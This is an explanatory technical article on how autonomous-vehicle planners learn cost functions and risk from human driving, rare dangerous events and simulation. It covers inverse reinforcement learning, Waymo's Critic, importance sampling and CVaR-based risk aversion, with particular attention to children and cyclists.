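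The penalty is also the same in every direction. A plan 30 cm closer to a pedestrian than the human driver's gets the same penalty as one 30 cm farther away.

Imitation can also fail by averaging different valid choices, a problem that a cost function avoids. Gonon and Billard (2023) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* that one walker may pass another on the left or on the right, while the paths in between lead to a collision. A network that averages the two sides would produce a path straight into the other person. A cost function can assign a low cost to both sides and a high cost to the middle.

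### From cost maps to scored trajectories

At each step of training, the network behind Wulfmeier and colleagues' early cost maps assigned a cost to every square of a 25 m by 25 m map. A planning algorithm calculated how often a driver following those costs would visit each square, and training lowered the cost of squares that people had visited more often than the algorithm had calculated. By a standard measure of distance, the best network's routes were about 30% closer to the human routes than those from the hand-written map were.

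But the learned costs were blurred around obstacles, because people mostly drove along the middle of paths and the recordings contained little about the edges. Wulfmeier and colleagues also deleted repeated positions so that time spent standing still would not dominate the training. That makes sense for learning routes, but it also removes any record of a driver waiting for someone to cross.

In a follow-up, *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) addressed the lack of information away from the recorded paths. They first trained the network to copy a hand-written cost map over the whole area, then refined it on human driving. Its routes were about 17% closer to the human ones than those of a network trained on the recordings alone. The hand-written rules used a height threshold that could reject gentle slopes and accept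 stairs. In the example maps, the refined network accepted the slopes and rejected the stairs.

Engineers could try the same approach for children by starting from a rule that gives them more room. But the second stage might undo the rule if the recorded drivers didn't follow it.

Later systems added time to the map. A square that is free now may contain a pedestrian in two seconds, so the Neural Motion Planner (2019) and ST-P3 (2022) estimated a cost volume, which gives each place a separate cost at each future moment. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, both learned to rank trajectories mainly by their distance from the human driver's. They also spent much of their training on places the vehicle couldn't reach.

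Other planners kept a short list of features and learned only the weights. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, generated 10 to 30 trajectories for each scene and used a network to predict how other road users would respond to each one. The cost had seven features:

- difference from the speed limit
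- peak acceleration or braking
- peak jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes
- peak sideways acceleration
- time gap to the vehicle ahead
- sideways distance to the nearest vehicle
- predicted collisions, weighted by their probability

With the learned weights, the planner chose trajectories closer to the human ones than it did with weights an expert had tuned by hand. In about 70% of 2,246 test scenes, the candidate closest to what the driver did was among the planner's top three. A neural network that scored the same trajectories without the seven features reached 69%, so a more flexible cost didn't help here. A network that directly predicted a speed and a lane change ended up 5.7 m from the human driver's position after five seconds, compared with 2.8 m for the learned cost. This comparison is biased toward the learned cost, though, because it uses the best of that method's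 three trajectories but only a single prediction from the network.

None of the seven features depends on whether the other road user is a child, an adult or a lorry. The sideways distance feature covers only vehicles, so passing very close to a pedestrian without a predicted collision adds nothing to the cost. Huang and colleagues also left out recordings in which the car averaged less than 3 m/s, in order to exclude cars waiting at red lights, but this would also exclude a car that crawled past a group of children. Because they only compared plans with recordings, their results show how closely the planner resembles a driver, not whether it would avoid a collision.

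### Adding what human examples leave out

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a hand-written cost with a learned one. The planner, built at the self-driving company Motional, first simulates many sequences of small changes in acceleration over the next eight seconds. It tracks how well each step turns out and explores the promising ones further. The hand-written cost used in this search includes a collision penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed, so the penalty is four times as large at 10 m/s as at 5 m/s. The search produces 100 candidates, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like one.

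Tomov and colleagues compared this planner with the search alone and with an older planner, DriveIRL, which applies a similar learned scorer to a simpler set of candidates. They tested all three in simulated encounters where another vehicle cut in at close range, and on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver.

| Planner | Collisions in 134 difficult cut-ins | Road miles per safety takeover |
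|---|---|---|
| Search with hand-written costs only | 31% | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 34% | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with a rule-based safety filter | 16% | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 17.9 |

The learned scorer did poorly when nothing else filtered out dangerous candidates, but much better with a safety filter or with candidates from the search. This suggests that much of the caution came from the hand-written parts. The road results are not clear-cut, because safety drivers took over whenever they felt unsafe, and simulations showed that many of those situations wouldn't have ended in a collision. The planners also used different software to smooth their trajectories.

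TreeIRL plans only the vehicle's speed along the middle of its lane, so it can slow down for a pedestrian but can't move over. Its search also considers only the nearest road user predicted to be within 2 m of the vehicle's path, so a child standing farther back has no effect on the search's hand-written cost.

The planner that Abouelazm and colleagues propose instead builds collisions into the training of the cost itself. They call their approach query-based, because the network estimates costs only for a sample of trajectories that the vehicle could actually follow, instead of for every place on a map. For each sampled trajectory, training tries to reduce:

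v = max(0, C* − C + m)

C* is the cost of the human driver's trajectory, C is the cost of the sampled trajectory, and m is the margin by which C should exceed C*. The margin grows with distance from the human trajectory and jumps if the sampled trajectory hits something or leaves the road. Suppose the human trajectory costs 10 and a trajectory that hits a cyclist costs 30. With a margin of 40, v is 10 − 30 + 40 = 20, and training pushes the cost of the colliding trajectory up towards 50. A harmless trajectory with the same cost of 30 and a margin of 5 would need no correction.

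Matching people and avoiding collisions were partly separate goals. When the margin accounted for only the most likely future, the plans were on average 0.64 m from the human trajectory and 0.12% of them collided. When it accounted for several possible futures, the plans were 0.71 m away and 0.07% collided. A few plans could account for these differences, but the pattern was similar when Abouelazm and colleagues replaced their margin with the one from ST-P3. The plans were then closer to the human trajectories but collided more often.

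They then tested the planner on 2.6 hours of recordings from Germany without retraining it. The full margin led to collisions in 0.68% of plans, compared with 1.71% for a margin based only on distance from the human driver. However, the learned costs were much less reliable for separating safe trajectories from unsafe ones. An unsafe trajectory had a higher cost than a safe one 63% of the time, down from 86% on the original data. Guessing would give 50%.

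This kind of training can teach a planner to avoid hitting people, but that is only part of being careful around them. The margin doesn't depend on who would be hit or at what speed, and it counts a fast, close pass as safe if there is no contact. Any extra room for a child therefore has to come from the human examples.

### A wheelchair among cooperative pedestrians

Human examples can also contain hidden assumptions about how other people will behave. Gonon and Billard learned a cost from 22 short recordings of people moving through a shopping mall and used it to steer a robotic wheelchair. The cost had terms for acceleration, departure from the desired velocity and closeness to others, plus one that rises steeply as a predicted collision gets nearer. The wheelchair planned its movements and those of up to three pedestrians together, looking for the combination with the lowest total cost.

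This looked safe in simulation. On recordings from a university campus not used for training, the version of the cost later used on the wheelchair produced no collisions, compared with 38 for a model in which each person kept walking at a constant velocity.

They then tested the wheelchair in five trials of about 15 m each along a busy corridor, and it completed four. In the other, it tried to pass between two people standing still, one of whom was distracted and hadn't seen it. The wheelchair began to turn away but didn't leave enough room, and a supervisor stopped it.

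Gonon and Billard give several reasons for this failure. The wheelchair wrongly estimated that the standing pedestrian was moving, followed its planned path imprecisely, and used a collision term that was inaccurate at close range. It also relied on the pedestrian to help avoid the collision. In the mall, people constantly made room for one another, so a small adjustment by each person was enough. Even in the successful trials, pedestrians generally did more than the wheelchair to prevent collisions.

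A cost learned from drivers could miss why they found a manoeuvre acceptable. A driver may pass an adult at 1.0 m because adults usually stay on the pavement and watch for cars. The recordings would show that the pass was acceptable, but not that the driver was relying on the pedestrian to cooperate, which a driver can't count on a small child to do. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning also infers how strongly people avoid bad outcomes, but it would still need some sign in the data that children are less predictable.

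### Waymo's Critic

Waymo uses the Critic, a learned model that evaluates driving, to find and correct poor behaviour, according to its December 2025 blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A large "teacher" model analyses driving and produces signals for training smaller "student" models, which take little enough computing power to run on huge numbers of recordings. The student models identify problematic situations and give feedback on the quality of the driving.

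Waymo uses this feedback in two ways to train the software that drives the car, which it calls the Driver. In simulation, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good actions and penalties for bad ones. On the road, the Critic flags poor driving by Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training examples and tests the retrained Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.

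A judge could get around some of the limits of human examples, because it can penalise driving too fast past a child even if most human drivers do it and no collision occurs. By August 2026, according to Waymo, the Critic was examining millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. It checks for safety problems, breaches of traffic law, rough turns and uncomfortable braking.

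These two Waymo accounts don't show whether the Critic makes the cars more careful around children. Waymo doesn't explain how the Critic weighs a small safety risk against an uncomfortable stop, which matters because stronger penalties for hard braking could discourage an urgent response. It also doesn't disclose who or what decided which driving counted as poor in the training data, how often the Critic misses a problem, or whether the Critic's standard is stricter near children and cyclists. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, similarly wrote that the December post revealed only "a little more" of the company's approach.

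Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the Critic and the simulator are all adapted from the same underlying AI model. If that model is poor at recognising when a child might run into the road, the Driver might not slow down, the simulator might not generate the situation, and the Critic might not flag the mistake. Waymo says that its driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual driving it once relied on for training. As human examples become a smaller part of the data, more of the cars' caution will depend on the Critic's evaluations.

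## Why are dangerous moments so hard to learn from?

A planner can learn from recordings how much room drivers leave when they pass a cyclist, because drivers do this all the time. But recordings of a cyclist falling in front of a car are extremely rare. Collecting more driving data adds few of them, and most ways of making them more common in training also change how much danger the planner expects.

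### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that when harmful events are rare enough, nearly all the available data carry no information about them. Even estimating how often such an event happens takes an enormous number of trials. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the typical relative error ε of an estimated probability p after N independent trials:

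ε ≈ √((1 − p)/(Np)), so for small p, N ≈ 1/(pε²)

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each trial, estimating that probability with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million trials. These would contain about 100 events, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance. Being 95% sure of an estimate within 10% would take nearly four times as many trials. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, so measuring that rate with a typical error of 10% would take about 10 billion miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered roughly 200 million miles.

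Learning to avoid a rare event is harder than counting it. At each step of training, every example calls for a small change to the network's weights, and the algorithm averages these changes over a batch of n examples to estimate the gradient. Liu and Feng consider a case in which the changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that only dangerous examples teach the network anything. They compare two estimates:

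g = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ and g_B = (1/n) Σ YᵢBᵢ

Yᵢ is the change computed from example i, and Bᵢ is 1 for a dangerous example and 0 for an ordinary one. The estimates g and g_B have the same expected value. But if the changes from ordinary examples are about as large as those from dangerous ones, the variance of g is at least 1/p times that of g_B, where p is the share of dangerous examples.

Suppose every ordinary example pushes a weight up or down by 1 at random, and one example in a million is dangerous and always pushes it up by 1. The average push is then one millionth. The noise in the estimate of that average is about 1/√n after n examples, so it takes a trillion examples for the signal to match the noise. If the algorithm sets the pushes from ordinary examples to zero, it takes only a million.

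A planner can't ignore ordinary driving in this way, because it learns from ordinary driving how to stay in its lane and make progress. Liu and Feng's approach is meant for a network that learns to provoke crashes in safety tests, and such a network has nothing to learn from uneventful traffic. They also point out that the problem gets worse as vehicles improve, since a safer fleet records fewer dangerous moments.

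### Four thousand clips from millions of miles

Waymo's search for unusual scenes shows how little of a fleet's driving is useful for this purpose. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of difficult situations taken from the company's driving logs. In a case study on one set of logs, automatic rules selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original driving. The released dataset has 4,021 segments, 2,037 of them for training.

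The rules for pedestrians flag people who are hard to see while crossing, who force the vehicle to avoid them by behaving unexpectedly, or who act unsafely because the vehicle is autonomous. The rules for cyclists flag riders losing control nearby and groups of riders. Most of the rules depend on labels from software that detects and tracks road users, so they would tend to miss anyone the software overlooked.

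The dataset's unusual scenes include detours around roadworks and encounters with cable cars, which are not necessarily dangerous, so near-collisions make up less than 0.03% of the driving.

Training on these scenes helped a little. Waymo's researchers tested a simple planner using the Rater Feedback Score, which compares a plan with trajectories that people have rated from 0 to 10. Training on the new segments raised the planner's score from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding images from more cameras raised it to 7.30.

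### What careful driving leaves out

Careful drivers rarely get into near misses, so recordings of their driving don't show what their caution prevented. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 passes, and a car at normal speed would hit them while a slower car would stop. If every recorded driver slows down, a million passes will contain about 100 successful stops and no collisions. The recordings show how much time the drivers lost by slowing down, but not how many people they would have hit at normal speed.

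A network that imitates drivers who slow down can copy this behavior without learning the reason for it. One that learns from outcomes needs data on what happens to drivers who don't slow down. In the earlier *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng make the related point that a planner must be trained on near misses as well as crashes, because only the two together show which actions determine whether the vehicle crashes.

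*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) also recommends using near misses, because they are much more common than crashes and give more precise estimates of risk. But near misses with vulnerable road users are still scarce. In the French and British recordings, for example, Varotto and colleagues studied only one close encounter with a child. According to *RCG* (2025), public driving datasets overwhelmingly show normal behaviour, while crash datasets are typically small and only a few include the road users' paths.

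### Repeating the dangerous examples

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means showing the network the same rare examples many times. This changes the probabilities it learns. If dangerous examples appear k times as often as they should, a network that fits its training data perfectly will turn a true probability p into:

p′ = kp/(1 − p + kp)

Suppose slowing down costs 1, hitting a pedestrian costs 100,000, and slowing down always prevents the collision. The planner should slow down wherever the expected cost of a collision is above 1. With k = 1,000, its estimates change as follows:

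| Place | True chance that someone steps out | Expected collision cost | Chance learned from oversampled data | Expected collision cost with that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded school gate | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| Quiet street with parked cars | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Open road with a clear view | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |

Using the true probabilities, the planner slows down only at the school gate. After oversampling, it also slows down on the quiet street, and it predicts that someone will step out at the school gate half the time. It would slow down almost anywhere a person might be hidden.

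For rare events, this has nearly the same effect as multiplying the penalty for a collision by 1,000. If an engineer wants a more cautious planner, it is better to choose that explicitly in the cost function than to get it by accident from the mix of training data.

The distortion is smaller when the danger is visible to the planner. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained a network on scenes with pasted-in pedestrians and cars, and it hardly slowed down on the unedited scenes, probably because the added objects were in plain view. If the pedestrian is hidden, the network may have no information to distinguish a dangerous scene from a safe one. This may partly explain why the planner that Ma and colleagues trained to avoid hidden hazards had much more contact with following cars in ordinary traffic.

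Engineers can undo the distortion by giving each copy of a repeated example less weight. If an example is copied a thousand times and each copy counts for a thousandth, the copies together count as much as the original. Copying makes training steadier because the example appears in more batches, but it doesn't show the network any new situations. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that a network trained on many copies can overfit, learning the particular examples instead of what dangerous situations have in common. They add that giving rare examples more weight in training often produces many false alarms.

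False alarms are a serious problem when danger is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary moments for every dangerous one, and a warning system catches 99% of the dangerous moments but goes off in 1% of the ordinary ones. It will give about 100 false alarms for every correct one. Bai and colleagues reduce the imbalance in stages, first filtering out moments that are clearly safe and then training a classifier on the harder ones. This worked better than earlier methods, but they tested it only on a simulated moon lander and a simulated walking robot.

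### Simulating danger and correcting for it

A simulator can produce new dangerous encounters instead of copies of old ones. Importance sampling makes them more common than they are in real traffic, then corrects for this in the final estimate:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ D(xᵢ) · p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

D(xᵢ) is 1 if simulation i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Simulation i has probability p₀(xᵢ) in ordinary traffic and q(xᵢ) in the altered simulator, so the ratio p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) reduces the weight of events that the simulator makes too common.

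Suppose pedestrians step out in 1 of 10,000 real encounters and the engineer raises this to 1 in 10 simulations. Each simulation in which someone steps out then has a weight of 0.001. If 10,000 simulations include 1,000 such pedestrians and the car hits 200 of them, the estimated collision probability is 200 × 0.001/10,000, or 2 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 simulations would probably contain no collisions.

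The best q would simulate only collisions, but finding it exactly would require already knowing p. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly simulating highway traffic, picking out the most dangerous runs, and adjusting the simulator to produce more like them. This produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary sampling did.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable in complicated scenes because the weights multiply. Suppose each random choice in a simulation, such as when a pedestrian starts walking, raises the average squared weight by 20%. The average squared weight is then about 6 after 10 choices and about 83 million after 100, at which point a few runs can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most such methods can handle only short scenes with few moving road users.

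*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) describes a way to handle longer and busier scenes. The simulated cars around the vehicle under test were trained to choose when to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, they behaved like recorded traffic. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, causing as many crashes as possible, because almost every moment was uneventful. The dense version discards moments when a crash is not possible in the near future (for example, within one second) and joins the rest, so that the reward for a crash passes directly between the moments that mattered. In the simpler task, it discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

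In simulated 400 m drives on a two-lane highway, the trained cars raised the crash rate from 1.58 in 10 million to 3.21 in 1,000. After reweighting, the estimated crash rate matched the one from ordinary simulation but took about 91,000 drives to obtain instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues also used the method to test a real car running Autoware in virtual traffic on two test tracks. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same idea but also starts its training from critical moments.

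These methods measure how often a planner crashes, and Feng and colleagues left training the planner itself to future work. A filter with a one-second horizon might work poorly for teaching a planner to anticipate danger. A car at 25 mph travels only 11 m in a second, so the filter could discard the moment when the driver should have started slowing for the parked van.

Reweighting also can't correct a mistake in p₀, the model of ordinary traffic. If real pedestrians step out twice as often as they do in p₀, the estimated risk from them will be half the true risk, however many simulations the engineer runs.

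### Training in generated danger

Reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator helps with the missing outcomes, because the planner can drive too fast past the van and experience the collision. How well this works depends on which dangers the planner meets. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compared several ways of choosing them. A planner trained on replayed recordings crashed in 18.65% of simulated tests. Training with other road users who actively created danger reduced this to 15.95%, and choosing scenes by how much the planner could still learn from them reduced it to 11.80%, which is still very high. This last planner also completed more of its route than the one trained on recordings (79% compared with 74%), so it didn't avoid crashes just by refusing to move.

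The choice of reward also matters. Xu and colleagues at Waymo compared two planners trained with reinforcement learning. Poutine, which was rewarded for its Rater Feedback Score, scored 7.99 on that metric, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded trajectory, scored 7.56. The planners also differed in their training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates simulated scenes. It is a version of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, adapted to produce matching camera and lidar data. According to Waymo, engineers can change the vehicle's actions, the road layout, the behaviour of other road users and the weather, or describe a new scene in words. Example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

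Engineers can also use the model to replay a real drive with a different decision and see the kind of outcome that recordings of careful drivers lack. They could test whether the car would have hit someone if it had not slowed down. Waymo instead gives the example of testing whether its car could safely have driven more confidently rather than yielding.

Nobody knows the natural frequency, p₀, of a particular generated scene, so engineers can't weight it reliably. They can use such scenes to test whether a vehicle would cope with a child running out from behind a van, but not to estimate how often that happens. A planner trained on many of these scenes without some other correction could become as overcautious as the one in the oversampling example.

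### Do simulated pedestrians behave like real ones?

There is little direct evidence that simulations of dangerous traffic resemble real dangerous traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes existing simulations as biased in how road users behave, how they move, and how often different situations occur. Its simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. *RCG* uses real crashes too, but to check whether a generated scene is plausible.

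Crash data can make simulated danger more realistic, but they are a biased sample of people. They leave out pedestrians who saw the car and jumped back in time, so a simulator that relied on crashes alone could contain too many pedestrians who never react.

The self-driving company Waabi reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. The score reflects how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether simulated children run into the road as often as real ones, and a high average could hide large errors in rare moments. Waymo says its world model is the most realistic to date by its internal benchmarks, but it gave no figures when it announced the model.

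Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, objected to relying on simulated data: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that only testing can show whether world models are good enough and that companies don't test enough. Waymo replied by pointing to its safety record on the road, but that record reflects the whole vehicle, which could be safe for other reasons even if its simulated pedestrians were unrealistic.

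The robotic wheelchair had no collisions in simulation, but a supervisor had to stop it in a real corridor. A better test for cars would compare how often real and simulated pedestrians step out, hesitate or turn back in the same situation, with separate results for children.

### Borrowing knowledge from language models

People typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, as Liu and Feng point out. They can do this without seeing thousands of children run into the road because they already know a lot about children. Language models trained on text and images may also contain some of this knowledge, so researchers have tried using them to make up for missing driving data.

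*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives camera images and the vehicle's recent motion to a large vision-language model. This model writes a description of the hazards, rates the risk as low, medium or high, and recommends a manoeuvre with a short reason. A second model turns this text into lists of numbers, which a smaller planner combines with the images and motion to produce a trajectory.

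On the validation part of Waymo's dataset, HERMES scored 6.81 with the written advice and 6.21 without it. Removing the vehicle's past motion lowered the score more, to 5.51. But people had checked the advice for these scenes, which they couldn't do on the road. The planner learned by copying recorded trajectories, so a "high risk" label would make it slow down only if the recorded drivers had slowed down in similar scenes.

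HERMES scored 7.39 on the official test scenes, where nobody checked the advice. This was the highest score among the five systems Tang and colleagues compared, but they list AutoVLA at 6.94, while Waymo's paper lists AutoVLA at 7.56, higher than HERMES's score. Other planners have since scored higher, including one with no language model. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that closely examines the parts of the camera images each candidate trajectory would pass through before scoring that trajectory.

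| Planner | Uses a language model | Overall score | Pedestrian scenes | Cyclist scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-VLA | Yes | 7.17 | 7.59 | 7.40 |
| HERMES | Yes | 7.39 | 7.65 | 7.17 |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.08 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| GGDriver | No | 8.11 | 8.10 | 7.85 |

GGDriver's result suggests that some rare scenes are difficult because planners miss small details, not because they lack general knowledge. A pedestrian 40 m away takes up very little of an image and can disappear when a network compresses the scene. All these scores come from open-loop tests, though, so they don't show whether any of the planners would have hit someone.

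Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, did run a closed-loop test, using Alpamayo 1.5, the network that often drove into stationary obstacles in the experiments by Cercola and colleagues. Its written reasoning is often wrong, so Seo and Joa adjusted how strongly the reasoning affects the trajectory. The network builds a trajectory in several small steps. At each one, they calculated the step with the reasoning (v₁) and without it (v₀), then used:

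v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)

Setting the weight w to 0 ignores the reasoning, and setting it to 1 leaves the network unchanged. Choosing w involved trying different weights on training scenes, measuring how close each finished plan came to the recorded drive, and training small networks to predict the best weight at each step.

In 300 simulated scenes, the vehicle caused 21 collisions without the reasoning, 13 with it at full strength and 7 with the adjusted weight. Comparing against the 21 may overstate how much the reasoning helps, because the network had learned to drive with it and might do badly if it lost any familiar input. Seo and Joa also ran each scene only once, so the difference between 13 and 7 could be partly due to chance.

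## How can a planner weigh a rare, severe harm more heavily than its average cost?

A planner may have an exact probability for a rare harm and still not slow down, because the harm's average cost is small. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van. Slowing down always costs 2, for the lost time. Keeping speed usually costs 0, but once in 1,000 passes someone steps out and it costs 1,000. To compare the two plans, the planner has to reduce the uncertain cost of keeping speed to a single number, and the method it uses determines whether the car slows down.

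| Rule | Keep speed | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 2 | Keep speed |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 2 | Keep speed |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 100 | 2 | Slow down |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 2 | Slow down |

The average, or expected, cost is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. The 99th percentile is the cost that 99% of passes don't exceed. Collisions make up only 0.1% of passes, so a planner that uses this percentile ignores them. A planner that uses the worst case would slow down for almost anything, because the worst-case cost would still be 1,000 if the chance of a collision were one in a billion.

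CVaR averages the costs over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Of 10,000 passes at normal speed, the worst 1% are 100 passes. Ten of these end in a collision and 90 cost nothing, so their average cost is 100.

The fraction determines how risk-averse the planner is. At 100%, CVaR is the same as the average, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the worst case. In this example, the planner would slow down at any fraction below 50%. But if someone stepped out only once in a million passes, CVaR over the worst 1% would be 0.1 and the car would keep its speed. It would slow down only if the fraction were below 0.05%.

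An average over such a small fraction is hard to estimate, even in simulation. If someone steps out once in 1,000 passes on average, a simulation of 1,000 passes has a 37% chance of containing no collision, and the planner would then estimate CVaR as zero.

### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a family of rules called coherent risk measures, which Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999. A coherent risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a number and meets four conditions:

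- If one plan never costs more than another, whatever happens, it doesn't count as riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of two costs together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

The 99th percentile violates the last condition. Suppose a route passes two vans, each with a 0.6% chance of a collision that costs 1,000. The 99th-percentile cost is 0 for each van alone but 1,000 for both together. A planner that checked the vans one at a time would measure no risk at either.

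Every coherent risk measure can be written in the same form, as Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, explain:

ρ(Z) = max Σ qᵢZᵢ, over all q in P

Zᵢ is the cost of outcome i, and q is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. The risk envelope, P, is the collection of sets the planner considers. The planner uses the highest average cost that any set in the envelope gives. This is the ordinary average if the envelope holds only the true probabilities, and the cost of the worst outcome if it holds every possible set. For CVaR over the worst 1%, the envelope holds every set that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as it really is. The planner therefore treats the one-in-1,000 collision as a one-in-10 collision, and multiplying 0.1 by the collision's cost of 1,000 gives the 100 in the table.

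This form also covers doubt about the probabilities. In a well-known experiment, people preferred to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mix, whether they were betting on red or on black. No single guess about the unknown urn explains both choices, but an envelope does, because it allows a different pessimistic guess for each bet. A planner's figure for how often people step out from behind vans is also an estimate, so there is good reason to allow for a higher one.

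Applying CVaR at every step of a plan can compound its pessimism. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stepping out, and the car then has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop. The true chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000. Applying CVaR over the worst 1% to the whole plan raises the effective chance to 1 in 1,000. Applying it at each of the two steps raises the effective chance to 1 in 10, which could make the car far more cautious than the engineer intended.

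### Telling risk-aversion from a heavier penalty

A driver who slows down for the van may be risk-averse, or may put the harm of hitting someone above 1,000. If the harm is above 2,000, slowing down also has the lower average cost, so we can't infer from this one choice which explanation is right. More choices of the same kind don't help much, because as long as a collision is the only possible cost of keeping speed and its probability is below 1%, CVaR over the worst 1% equals the average with the harm multiplied by 100.

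CVaR and a larger penalty on the harm can lead to different choices when slowing down also carries a rare, large cost. Suppose slowing down has a cost of 2 in 99% of passes, but in the other 1% the car gets stuck at a level crossing, for a total cost of 150. CVaR over the worst 1% is then 150 for slowing down and 100 for keeping speed, so the risk-averse planner keeps its speed. A planner that uses the average and multiplies the harm by 100 gets about 3.5 for slowing down and 100 for keeping speed, so it slows down. CVaR gives extra weight to any rare, large cost, including a long delay. An engineer who wants extra caution around people should apply CVaR to injuries alone, or raise the penalty for them.

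Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people minimise an average cost, so it has to explain all of their caution through the weights in the cost function. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to infer a general coherent risk measure as well. Their method starts with an envelope containing every possible set of probabilities. For each recorded choice, it calculates the highest expected cost the driver could have accepted if the choice was optimal. It then removes any set of probabilities that would give the choice a higher expected cost.

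If the cost weights are also unknown, a choice reveals only products of a probability and a weight. For example, slowing down for the van shows that the driver's probability of a collision times the collision's cost is above 2. The method separates probabilities from weights by scaling the weights to add up to 1, as the probabilities already do. Suppose there are two outcomes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and two cost features with weights 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.12 and 0.18 for the first outcome, and 0.28 and 0.42 for the second. Adding the products for each outcome gives back 0.3 and 0.7, and adding them for each feature gives back 0.4 and 0.6. This works only if the method recovers the products accurately, which it can't guarantee. In an artificial test with 200 choices, the recovered weights were close to the true ones.

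### A driving game with an erratic leader

Singh and colleagues tested a later version of the method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. An earlier version of the game used a joystick and simpler vehicle physics. The participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car carried on, accelerated or braked with a probability of 30% each, or changed lanes with a probability of 10%. The participants knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

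Each person practised for about a minute, drove for another minute to provide training data, and drove for a final minute to test the predictions. The cost had six features, including getting too close, falling too far behind and changing acceleration abruptly. Singh and colleagues fitted one model with a risk envelope and another that minimised the average cost under the leader's true probabilities.

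The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than the risk-neutral model for all ten people, with errors 2.6% to 22% lower and about 11% lower on average. It helped most with a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. For this person, the inferred probability that the leader would brake ranged from roughly 50% to 85%. At one moment when the gap was small, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of 89% to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model rated closing the gap further as more likely. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver least well when the cars were far apart, sometimes predicting braking too early. The two models did about equally well for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back.

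Fitting the risk-neutral model could have given it a heavier penalty for getting too close, but its best fit still predicted the cautious driver worse than the risk-sensitive model did. This is some evidence that weights alone can't reproduce this kind of caution. Singh and colleagues also note that the two models' weights for this driver were very similar, although the weight on getting too close was about twice as high in the risk-sensitive model.

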